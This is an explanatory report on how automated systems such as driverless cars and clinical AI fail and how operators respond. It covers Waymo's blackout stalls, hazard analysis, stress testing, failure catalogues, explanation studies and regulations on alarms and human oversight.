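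A shortage of people may not fully explain the delays in San Francisco. If about 70 workers were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, they could have answered 8,400 an hour, or about ten for each Waymo car in the area. Either the answers took much longer, many workers were unavailable or not certified for this type of question, or the queue worked badly. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suspects the queue. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry. Some of the stalled taxis were also blocking each other, so a worker who answered requests in the order they arrived might have cleared the third car in a line while the first still couldn't move.

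Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a live lane while it waits for help counts as Level 4. A Level 4 car is supposed to reach a safe state without human help. Smith argues that if the car just stops where a human driver would not, it may be closer to a Level 3 car whose human backup sits in an office instead of the driver's seat.

### An ambulance delayed by 40 minutes

In January, Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). City officials gave details at a hearing on 2 March. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists at least three cars that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.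 More than 60 cars had to be retrieved manually. Waymo's own staff or tow trucks retrieved most of them, but emergency workers moved at least two.

The city's emergency staff also had trouble reaching Waymo to report blocked roads. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the delays on the same surge in requests that had caused the blockages.

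Remote staff can't always clear a road, even when they answer. On 1 March, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer got in and drove the car away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo doesn't let its remote workers drive the cars, so they could not have done this. The rule protects the public from remote driving over a slow connection, but it means that someone nearby has to move a car that doesn't follow advice or can't find a path.

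Koopman told Fortune that the blackout was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo told the hearing that it had wanted to get passengers to their destinations first. An earlier pause would have kept more cars out of the area, though those already there would still have needed answers from remote workers or a place to park.

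### Asking fewer questions

Waymo apologised for its poor communication with the city and described several changes. It now sends information about power cuts to the whole fleet so that the cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It has also revised its emergency procedures, given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo said it had improved staffing for large incidents but could not say how many people it had added, and would not commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices.

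Of these changes, the software update probably matters most. In the invented fleet, cutting requests from 20 per car per hour to 2 would reduce the number of workers needed from 167 to 17. Any company would struggle to find 150 extra trained workers on a Saturday evening. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days, and the thousands of successful crossings suggest many of them were unnecessary. Those unnecessary checks were in effect false alarms, and they delayed help for cars that needed it.

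A car may now cross a junction where it should have asked for help. Waymo could limit this risk by having cars ask only when the software detects something besides the dark traffic light, such as a police officer directing traffic. Waymo has not published results on how the updated cars behave in a blackout.

Running fewer cars also helps. Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and offers fewer taxis when necessary. This works best if the company acts early, since a car already stuck at a junction can't leave without help.

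*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, criticises Waymo for employing about half of its remote workers in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. It also warns about slow connections, citing research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for workers in the US and 250 for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second matters much less when a worker is only advising a stopped car, because each answer takes seconds. The wrong answer in Austin came from a worker in Michigan, and Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that the location of its workers had played no part in the blackout.

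The inquiry's most useful finding is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Waymo argues that this number is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because they resolve the vast majority of their questions before a worker answers. That may be fair, but staffing depends on how many requests the cars make and how long each one takes. Waymo has published rough totals but keeps its ratio of workers to cars confidential. San Francisco's officials therefore can't calculate how many workers the next blackout would require, or check whether Waymo has them.

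## Can a network's failures be listed and rehearsed in advance?

A driver, a nurse or a remote worker will respond better to an alarm if someone has worked out the response beforehand. Jack Garman could do this for Apollo 11 because the computer had only about 40 program alarms, and MIT's programmers had written every one and knew what triggered it. The strongest objection to treating Apollo as a model for neural networks is that nobody writes a network's failures into its code, so there is no list to start from. Engineers can still list most of the ways a network's output can be wrong, but not all the situations that will make it wrong.

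### Few kinds of wrong output, countless triggers

Hazard analysis is a systematic search, before a system goes into use, for the ways in which it could cause harm. In a method from the chemical industry called HAZOP, a team takes each output of the system and asks what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Here is how it might begin for two networks:

| Guide word | Pedestrian detector | Sepsis score |
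|---|---|---|
| Absent | No box around a person | No score, because a laboratory result is missing |
| Late | The first box appears when the person is 10 metres away | The score rises after treatment has begun |
| Wrong | The label "other" on a person | A high score for a patient who is recovering normally from surgery |

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may need new guide words, such as "is biased" and "is a lie". They also recommend STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which covers the people and organisations around the software, because harm can arise even when every part works as intended. One team applied STPA to a learned system for monitoring drug prescriptions and found previously unrecognised hazards.

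These methods suit networks fairly well, because a detector can go wrong in only a few ways. It can miss a person, report one who isn't there, or get the position or label wrong. But the table does not show which images will cause a miss. With ordinary software, engineers could look for the answer in a written specification and in the code. According to the National Academies, a network's specification is its training examples, which are always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading. Engineers have to assume that the network's answer for an input between two training examples will fall between the answers for those two.

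Engineers cannot test a network for long enough to show that it will almost never fail. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb, a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has about a 50 percent chance of running for another *n* hours without failing, if engineers know nothing else about it. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, they would need about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, this would take more than a century. Aircraft software needs far less testing because engineers can examine its design in a way they cannot examine a network. If that examination makes them 95 percent confident that the software contains no faults, *n* hours without a failure are good evidence for another 10*n*.

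### Known and unknown scenarios

Carmakers use a related kind of analysis called SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with harm from a system in which nothing is broken, such as a working camera that faces a low sun. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Clear day, pedestrian at a crossing | Low sun, pedestrian at a crossing |
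| **Unknown** | Untested, but the car would cope | Untested, and the car would hit someone |

Developers try to fix the known unsafe scenarios, or keep the car out of them, and to discover the unknown ones. They can never be sure that the bottom right box is empty, but the Good–Turing estimate, a formula from statistics, indicates roughly how much remains to be found:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ failures seen so far

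Suppose a company has recorded 200 failures, and 30 kinds of failure have appeared only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 30 ÷ 200, or 15 percent. If the company later has 2,000 recorded failures and 240 kinds have appeared only once, the chance is still about 12 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby warn of this pattern in driving, where difficult cases do not seem to become rarer as engineers collect more of them.

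### Searching for weak spots

Engineers can automate part of the search. One approach looks for groups of similar inputs on which a network often errs:

1. Run the network on labelled images and mark its errors.
2. Use a second network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers.
3. Look for clusters in which errors are unusually common.
4. Describe what the images in each cluster have in common, for example "pedestrians with umbrellas at dusk".

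Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested a method of this type, *Domino*, on 1,235 cases in which they already knew the weak group. Domino identified 36 percent of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and generated exactly the right name in 35 percent of cases. It missed the rest even though the data contained examples of them. No such method can find a group that has no examples in the data.

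Some of the clusters may also be due to chance. If a network errs on 5 percent of images overall, a random group of 20 images will contain four or more errors about 1.6 percent of the time. A program that examines 1,000 such groups will therefore produce about 16 false leads on average, and engineers need new images to check each lead.

A simulator can produce situations that nobody has recorded, but random trials are inefficient. If one run in 100,000 ends in a crash, engineers need about a million runs to see ten. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the other road users and the errors in the car's sensors. It earns a reward for causing a crash, and a bigger one if the events leading up to the crash are likely, so it gradually learns to produce plausible crashes.

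Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes that no car could have avoided, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. They built knowledge about driving into the search's reward and got a wider range of failures.

The results still depend on what the simulator contains. The simulator Gilpin used to recreate the Uber crash could not show a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, so no search in it could have found that crash. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels by another car, as happened in the Cruise crash. Networks can also fail after changes that look minor to a person. The National Academies describe a racing drone that beat a human champion in trials but lost easily to human pilots after the organisers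 changed the track slightly.

### One response for many causes

The best reply to the objection is that Garman's notes did not list causes either. Code 1202 meant that the computer had run out of room for jobs, whatever the cause. The response was right even though the cause was a flood of radar pulses that nobody in Houston had anticipated. Engineers could likewise group a network's failures by what the system can no longer do.

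Bloomfield and Rushby report a similar argument about cars. Countless circumstances can lead to a collision, but in the last second a car has only a few possible responses, mainly braking and swerving. A simple emergency system might therefore be enough if it always chose the right response.

They also give reasons for doubt. Crashes are more varied than this suggests, and one US classification has 37 categories. In American Automobile Association tests, automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a car several simple backups, each for narrow conditions, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and cameras with a lower speed for motorways.

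A group can also be too broad. The Cruise car responded to every side impact by pulling over, which was disastrous when a person was under the car. Each group therefore needs exceptions, like the one in Garman's notes for alarms that came too often.

### An entry for a pedestrian detector

This invented entry is for a driverless car whose cameras may no longer find pedestrians reliably:

| Part of the entry | Content |
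|---|---|
| Trigger | Any of these: the lidar tracks a person-sized object for 0.3 seconds and the cameras report nothing there; an object's label changes three times in a second; the cameras miss two traffic signs that are on the map |
| What still works | Lidar detection of objects within 20 metres, brakes, steering, position on the map |
| Response | Slow to 40 km/h or less, treat every object as a person, and leave the road at the next safe place |
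| Exceptions | If the lidar is also faulty, stop. If the car is on a railway crossing, clear it first. If the car has just hit something, stay put and call for a person to check |
| Evidence to check | Does the lidar still detect parked cars that are on the car's recent record? Do the cameras find the next sign? Has the trigger recurred within a minute? |

The speed limit follows from the 20 metres. If the car needs half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, its speed *v* must satisfy:

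0.5 × v + v² ÷ (2 × 6) ≤ 20

The highest speed that does so is 12.8 metres per second (46 km/h), so 40 km/h leaves a small margin. An engineer can do this calculation months in advance for a driver who cannot do it in traffic.

The entry covers glare, dirt, darkness and a faulty cable without distinguishing between them. It does not cover a person whom both the cameras and the lidar miss, because then nothing triggers it. The three triggers would also need testing on ordinary roads, since frequent false alarms would make the car drive very slowly for no reason.

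A hospital could write a similar entry for software that reads chest X-rays. The trigger is an image that a monitor flags as unreliable, and the response is for a radiologist to read it without the software. The exception could put a number on "too often", which Bales's rule left vague. If the monitor normally flags 2 percent of images and a scanner produces 50 a day, that scanner averages one flag a day. Eight or more in a day would happen by chance about once in 100,000 days, so at that point the hospital should stop using the software on that scanner and find out what has changed.

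### Which explanations led to the right remedy

An entry on a list helps only if the operator can match it to what has happened. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested how much an explanation has to include. Seventy people with little or no expertise watched a simulated robot try to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot failed for one of six reasons, for example because another object hid the one it needed. Participants named the cause and chose a remedy, first for six failures without any explanation and then for twelve more. During those twelve, each group received a different type of message:

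| Message | Example |
|---|---|
| None | |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the milk |
| Failed action and reason | It could not find the milk because something is hiding it |
| Last success and failed action | It scanned the table but could not find the milk |
| All three | It scanned the table but could not find the milk because something is hiding it |

People given a reason improved more at choosing the remedy than people given no explanation, and more at naming the cause than people told only which action had failed. Including the last successful action helped people name the cause but had no significant overall effect on their choice of remedy. The full message worked best overall, particularly for faults inside the robot that the pictures did not show. An earlier version of the experiment, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), also found that reasons improved the choice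 of remedy.

Das and colleagues then trained a network to generate the full message. In an office that was new to it, an average of 82 percent of its messages were exactly right. It often confused "too far away" with "too close to other objects", which could have led a person to move the wrong thing and fail to help the robot. In a second experiment, with 41 people, the generated messages worked about as well as scripted ones. But the researchers had picked the best of ten trained versions by its score on the same office scenes, which probably made the network look better than it was.

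The experiments support giving operators a reason for a failure, but they tested this under favourable conditions. The researchers had listed all six causes beforehand, each cause had one remedy, and participants had a minute or two for each failure. The groups were also small, with 12 to 15 people each.

Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, used similar messages with a real robot that put household objects on a shelf with help from 55 people. Whether people resolved a failure depended on both the type of failure and the level of detail in the message. The robot also gave an instruction, such as "Hand it to me", so people did not have to work out the remedy, and the study was therefore not a replication. After early trials showed that the shortest messages were not enough by themselves, the researchers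 added gestures, such as a shake of the robot's head.

### Eighty experts and a crew of four

In *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations*, Wu, Parisi and colleagues counted 362 anomalies on the 11 crewed Apollo missions and classed 35 as significant. NASA had a planned response for the vast majority of anomalies in spaceflight, but Wu and colleagues note that a planned response may be wrong if the cause is not the one the planners expected.

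Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice in its first minute, and the cockpit alarms indicated a complete loss of electrical power. The data reaching Houston began to look like random numbers. One controller had happened to see the same pattern in an earlier test and knew it came from the equipment that prepares sensor readings for transmission. The crew switched that equipment to its other power source, and the readings returned. No list contained this fix, and a controller who didn't remember that test might not have found it in time.

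On Apollo 14, about four hours before the descent, controllers in Houston noticed that the landing computer had received an abort command nobody had given. The likely cause was a loose piece of metal in a switch. Programmers at MIT wrote a procedure to make the computer ignore the switch, but several simulated landings with it crashed before they got it right. A written response can itself be dangerous if nobody has rehearsed it.

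NASA now has to plan for crews who cannot wait for help from the ground. McTigue, Parisi and colleagues report in *Extreme Problem Solving* that more than 80 experts in 22 specialties, with over 600 years of combined console experience, are ready to help when something goes wrong on the International Space Station. A crew on the way to Mars would have about four people, and a message could take 20 minutes each way. Astronauts often cannot see the data that the ground uses, and their training encourages them to follow the ground's procedures exactly. McTigue and colleagues conclude that a Mars crew would need access to the data, refresher training on board, and tools that help them form and test hypotheses.

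A driver has even less support than that crew and has seconds to act rather than minutes, so it is unrealistic to expect drivers to diagnose a network's failure, however good the explanation. The car has to select the entry and carry out most of it. A nurse with a doubtful sepsis alert is better off, because the nurse can read the patient's notes and usually phone a doctor.

### Practising with staged failures

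Bales learned more from the abort in the July 1969 simulation than a written rule could have taught him. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this kind of practice in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, but even they did not check everything they should have.

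How trainers present a failure also matters. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies they had all practised, such as a stall. The pilots responded well and similarly when the emergencies came in the usual way, but less appropriately and with wide variation when they came unexpectedly. They had learned what to do in a stall but had less practice recognising one. Drivers who practise takeovers only after an instructor announces them may have the same weakness.

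Airport security addresses this problem with software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener that the weapon was not real. A radiology department could insert old cases in which its diagnostic software is known to have been wrong. If the software made a serious error once in 2,000 scans, a radiologist who read 50 a day would see one about every 40 working days. Adding one staged error per 100 scans would raise this to about one every two days. People miss a smaller share of hazards when hazards are more common, so the staged errors might help radiologists catch real ones just by being frequent, in addition to what radiologists learn from them.

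Staging failures on the road is harder. A practice takeover request on a quiet motorway is a false alarm unless the driver learns at once that it was a drill, and repeated false alarms could make drivers slower to respond to real ones. A simulator avoids this problem, but few car owners will use one.

### When the list is wrong

The National Academies' study accepts that any list of failures will be incomplete and recommends that each network have its own detector for unfamiliar inputs. It also describes a paradox in building one. Engineers who collect examples of unfamiliar inputs will usually want to train the network on them, which makes those inputs familiar. They can hold some examples back for testing, but the result is valid only if future surprises resemble those examples, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

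The detector may also lack the information it needs, because a network learns only the features that its task requires. If the network has learned to tell cars from bicycles by their width, it may not distinguish a horse-drawn cart from an ordinary car, and the detector will not raise an alarm.

The study proposes replacing a single accuracy figure with a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing in rain. Engineers would set an error target for each scenario based on the harm that errors could do, and collect enough training data to meet it. Separate teams would write their own requirements, and close agreement between them would suggest that they had not overlooked much. This is a research programme more than a finished method. The study reflects what was known at the end of 2024, when mathematical verification worked only on small test problems and not on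 networks like those used in cars.

Narrowing a system's task shortens the list of possible failures. At a webinar that Frueh covered, George Pappas, the study's chair, said that safety engineers restrict where a system operates, while machine learning researchers want it to work everywhere. The list for a shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to include cyclists. The list for software approved for one make of scanner can leave out other makes, provided that somebody stops the hospital from connecting those scanners.

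For everything else, the study recommends an "outer loop", in which the developer detects something new, collects examples, retrains the network and tests it again. This can take weeks or months, and in the meantime the operator needs a general response, such as slowing down or reading the scan unaided. The loop also starts only when somebody notices and reports the failure. Jonathan How, another member of the committee, wants companies to report near misses as well as accidents, which would let a manufacturer add a failure to its list before its own cars meet the same situation.

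## What do laws and standards require of alarms and explanations?

Few laws require a manufacturer to list its network's failures, prepare a response to each and rehearse those responses with operators. Most rules instead require a company to supply information or build in a control. The strongest requirements for evidence of how people respond are in older rules for medical devices and aircraft, not in the new rules for AI.

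### Interpretable output under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. In medicine, these might be a software company and a hospital. Articles 13 and 14 apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the text in its marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the Act does not seem to require heat maps or written reasons.

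Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

- understand the system's limits and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system in a safe state.

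These measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The article does not mention how much time a person has to respond or how often they must respond correctly.

A deployer, such as a hospital, also has duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

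The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the provider only has to enable awareness of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since clinicians in the Michigan experiment on withheld predictions left out more of the needed treatments even though they had confirmed what the message meant.

### Later dates for hospitals and an indirect route for cars

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

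Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers later units of the same type and model, so a private hospital could buy an older design in 2029 without the provider having to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Neural networks often need retraining, so how many systems stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change.

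The device industry wanted to be regulated only under medical device law. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe expressed disappointment that devices stayed under the high-risk rules. The Commission still has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the AI Act's requirements can be limited because device law already gives equal protection. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) discusses a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would move devices to Section B of the Act's list of products.

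Cars are already in Section B, so Articles 13 and 14 do not bind carmakers directly. Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has had to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles and aviation. For now, Article 14 does not protect drivers who receive a takeover request.

### Software that a clinician can review

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

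1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The first condition excludes most deep learning software that reads scans or heart rhythms from the exemption. For the rest, the fourth condition makes the exemption depend on an explanation. The FDA issued guidance on these conditions in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The 2022 version excluded software for time-critical decisions, partly because clinicians may not have time for an independent review. The fourth condition requires only that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so a company does not have to show that they do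 so or that they catch errors when they do.

Software outside the exemption needs the FDA's permission if its risk is high enough. In January 2025 the agency issued draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI-enabled devices. The FDA says the draft covers a device's whole life, from design to maintenance. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it encourages clear labelling of what the AI does and its limits. The FDA has put a final version on its "B-list" of guidance it intends to publish as resources permit. Final guidance is still a recommendation, but a company that doesn't follow it must satisfy the agency in some other way.

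An older FDA document, the 2016 guidance on human factors, calls for more evidence about people. It recommends that companies test the final design with at least 15 representative users from each distinct group, such as nurses or surgeons. The users perform critical tasks under realistic conditions. These are tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and they would usually include responding to an urgent alarm.

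### Medical and industrial alarms

The international standard IEC 60601-1-8 covers alarms in electrical medical equipment. It dates from 2006 in its current edition, with amendments in 2012 and 2020. Manufacturers follow it because regulators accept it as evidence of safety. They assign each alarm a priority according to the harm that could follow if nobody responds and how soon that harm could begin:

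| Possible harm | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low or no alarm |

"Immediate" means a person usually has too little time to correct the problem, and "prompt" means a person usually has enough. A high-priority alarm has a flashing red light and, in the traditional scheme, a burst of ten tones. A medium-priority alarm has a flashing yellow light and three tones.

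A nurse can therefore tell from across the room how urgent an alarm is, but not how likely it is to be true, because the table does not include that likelihood. A sepsis alert that is right 12 percent of the time could have the same priority as one that is right 90 percent of the time.

Process industries enforce their strict definition of an alarm through the American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. A team reviews every proposed alarm and records its likely cause, the correct response, the time available and the consequence of doing nothing. If there is nothing for the operator to do, the team removes the alarm. Garman's handwritten notes for Apollo 11 were a small version of this record.

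The industrial standards also cover how often alarms occur once a plant is running. A common target is about six an hour for one operator, and about 12 an hour is the most an operator can manage. The hypothetical car monitor that raised an alarm every ten seconds would produce 360 an hour, 60 times the target. These standards are voluntary, and alarm rates measure an operator's workload, not whether the operator responded correctly.

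### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021 and covers cars that keep their lane at Level 3. It originally applied up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. It sets out a sequence for manufacturers to build into the car:

1. The car checks that the driver is available, for example from head movements or eye closure.
2. When it needs the driver, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand.
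3. It must intensify the request within four seconds.
4. If the driver has not responded, it may begin a controlled stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. After a severe failure it can begin at once.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. It has to keep driving safely for that distance, and if a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. The regulation therefore doesn't depend on every driver responding in time, but it offers no protection against a failure that triggers no alarm.

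UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 cars. UNECE, the UN body that administers vehicle rules, warns in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) that drivers may supervise Level 2 systems less as the systems improve. In 2026 its vehicle forum also adopted a regulation on drowsiness warnings, by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026).

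### A new regulation that is not yet in force

On 24 June 2026 the forum approved the first global rules for automated driving in general, including driverless cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method for validating vehicles. The rules are set out in two texts. One is due to become UN Regulation 185. A United Nations notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The other text is a technical regulation that countries such as the US can write into their own law.

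These rules set fewer fixed numerical requirements than Regulation 157. They rely more on a company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail tests, according to the forum's session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*).

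If a feature needs a person as backup, the car must check that this person is ready before it hands over control, and bring itself to a safe state if they do not respond. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a security company, presents this as a way to prevent confusion about who is driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the draft also has a criterion for whether a person is looking at the area relevant to driving. This is hard to check. In the Ford crash in Philadelphia, the car's camera could not distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it.

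Regulators are still working out what evidence will satisfy these rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance for manufacturers and authorities on this question.

### How many drivers can avoid the harm?

Carmakers also follow voluntary standards from ISO, the international standards body. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers SOTIF analysis. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends these standards to AI. It requires an argument, backed by evidence, that errors in an AI component's output do not create an unreasonable risk.

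ISO 26262 contains an unusually direct question about people. Engineers who rate a hazard must estimate its *controllability*, the share of drivers or others who could avoid the harm:

| Class | Share able to avoid harm |
|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

A lower share generally leads to stricter design requirements. The standard mentions tests with 20 drivers as a basic check, but engineers may also rely on judgement. A carmaker that assumes most drivers will respond to an alarm could therefore get a less strict classification without running an experiment.

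### Explanations that suit the task and the time

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most specific proposals on explanations. Its 2024 concept paper proposed that companies match the detail of an explanation to the user's task, situation and expertise, and consider urgency when deciding when to show it. A pilot with five seconds to act might get an instruction, while an air traffic controller planning ten minutes ahead could get the reasons and alternatives. In November 2025, EASA followed with a formal proposal on trustworthy AI that includes human factors.

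This comes closer to an operator's needs than Article 13 of the AI Act, which does not mention time. But designing an explanation for a task does not ensure that people will read it correctly. Clinicians misread the Michigan heat maps, which were designed for them.

US aviation law goes further. Since 2013, 14 CFR 25.1302 has required the applicant to show that trained flight crews can safely perform all the tasks associated with the equipment. Manufacturers often show this with pilots in simulators.

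### Information or proof?

| Text | State in December 2026 | Evidence about operators |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Apply to medical devices from August 2028 | No required test of responses |
| US decision-support exemption | In force | The clinician must be able to review the basis |
| FDA human factors guidance | Final since 2016, not binding | Tests with at least 15 users per group |
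| IEC 60601-1-8 | Last amended in 2020 | Usability evaluation, but no required success rate |
| ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | Voluntary | A recorded response and counts of alarms |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force since 2021 | Checks that the driver is available |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Left largely to the safety case |
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | An estimate of how many drivers can avoid harm |
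| 14 CFR 25.1302 | In force since 2013 | The applicant must show that crews can do their tasks |

Only the aviation rule clearly makes evidence of performance a legal requirement, but it doesn't specify what share of pilots must respond correctly.

The case for requiring proof is that supplying information often fails to change what people do. In the experiments with clinicians, plausible explanations did little to help them catch a model's errors. A law that requires only information also lets a company blame the operator who missed it. One expert says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." Tests need not be enormous, since Jabbour and colleagues found the problem with withheld predictions by testing 259 clinicians.

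Proving that almost everyone responds correctly is much harder. If all *n* participants in a test succeed, the success rate *p* that the test supports with 95 percent confidence is given by:

pⁿ = 0.05

| Participants, all successful | Success rate supported |
|---|---|
| 15 | 82% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A single mistake would raise the number needed. Participants in a test are also probably more alert than ordinary drivers.

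Updates are another difficulty, because companies might put off improvements if every retrained network needed a new trial. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through companies' management processes, partly to avoid product-specific tests and new approvals for updated models, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

A fixed pass mark could also keep useful devices out of hospitals. Suppose an alarm catches 600 of 1,000 sepsis cases that staff would otherwise have found too late, and staff respond correctly to half of those 600 alarms. A rule that required correct responses to 90 percent of true alarms would ban the device, and the 300 patients it would have helped would lose that benefit.

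Comparing operators who have the alarm with operators who don't avoids this problem and takes fewer people than supporting a claim of 99 percent. If an alarm raises the share of correct responses from 50 to 70 percent, a trial with about 90 people in each group has roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The company could repeat the trial when it changes the alarm or the explanation, rather than each time it retrains the network behind them.

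Records from daily use could provide evidence that a short trial can't. The AI Act already requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but the logs don't have to show whether the operator responded correctly. Hospitals could collect much of this information, as hospitals using the sepsis system TREWS did when clinicians evaluated its alerts.
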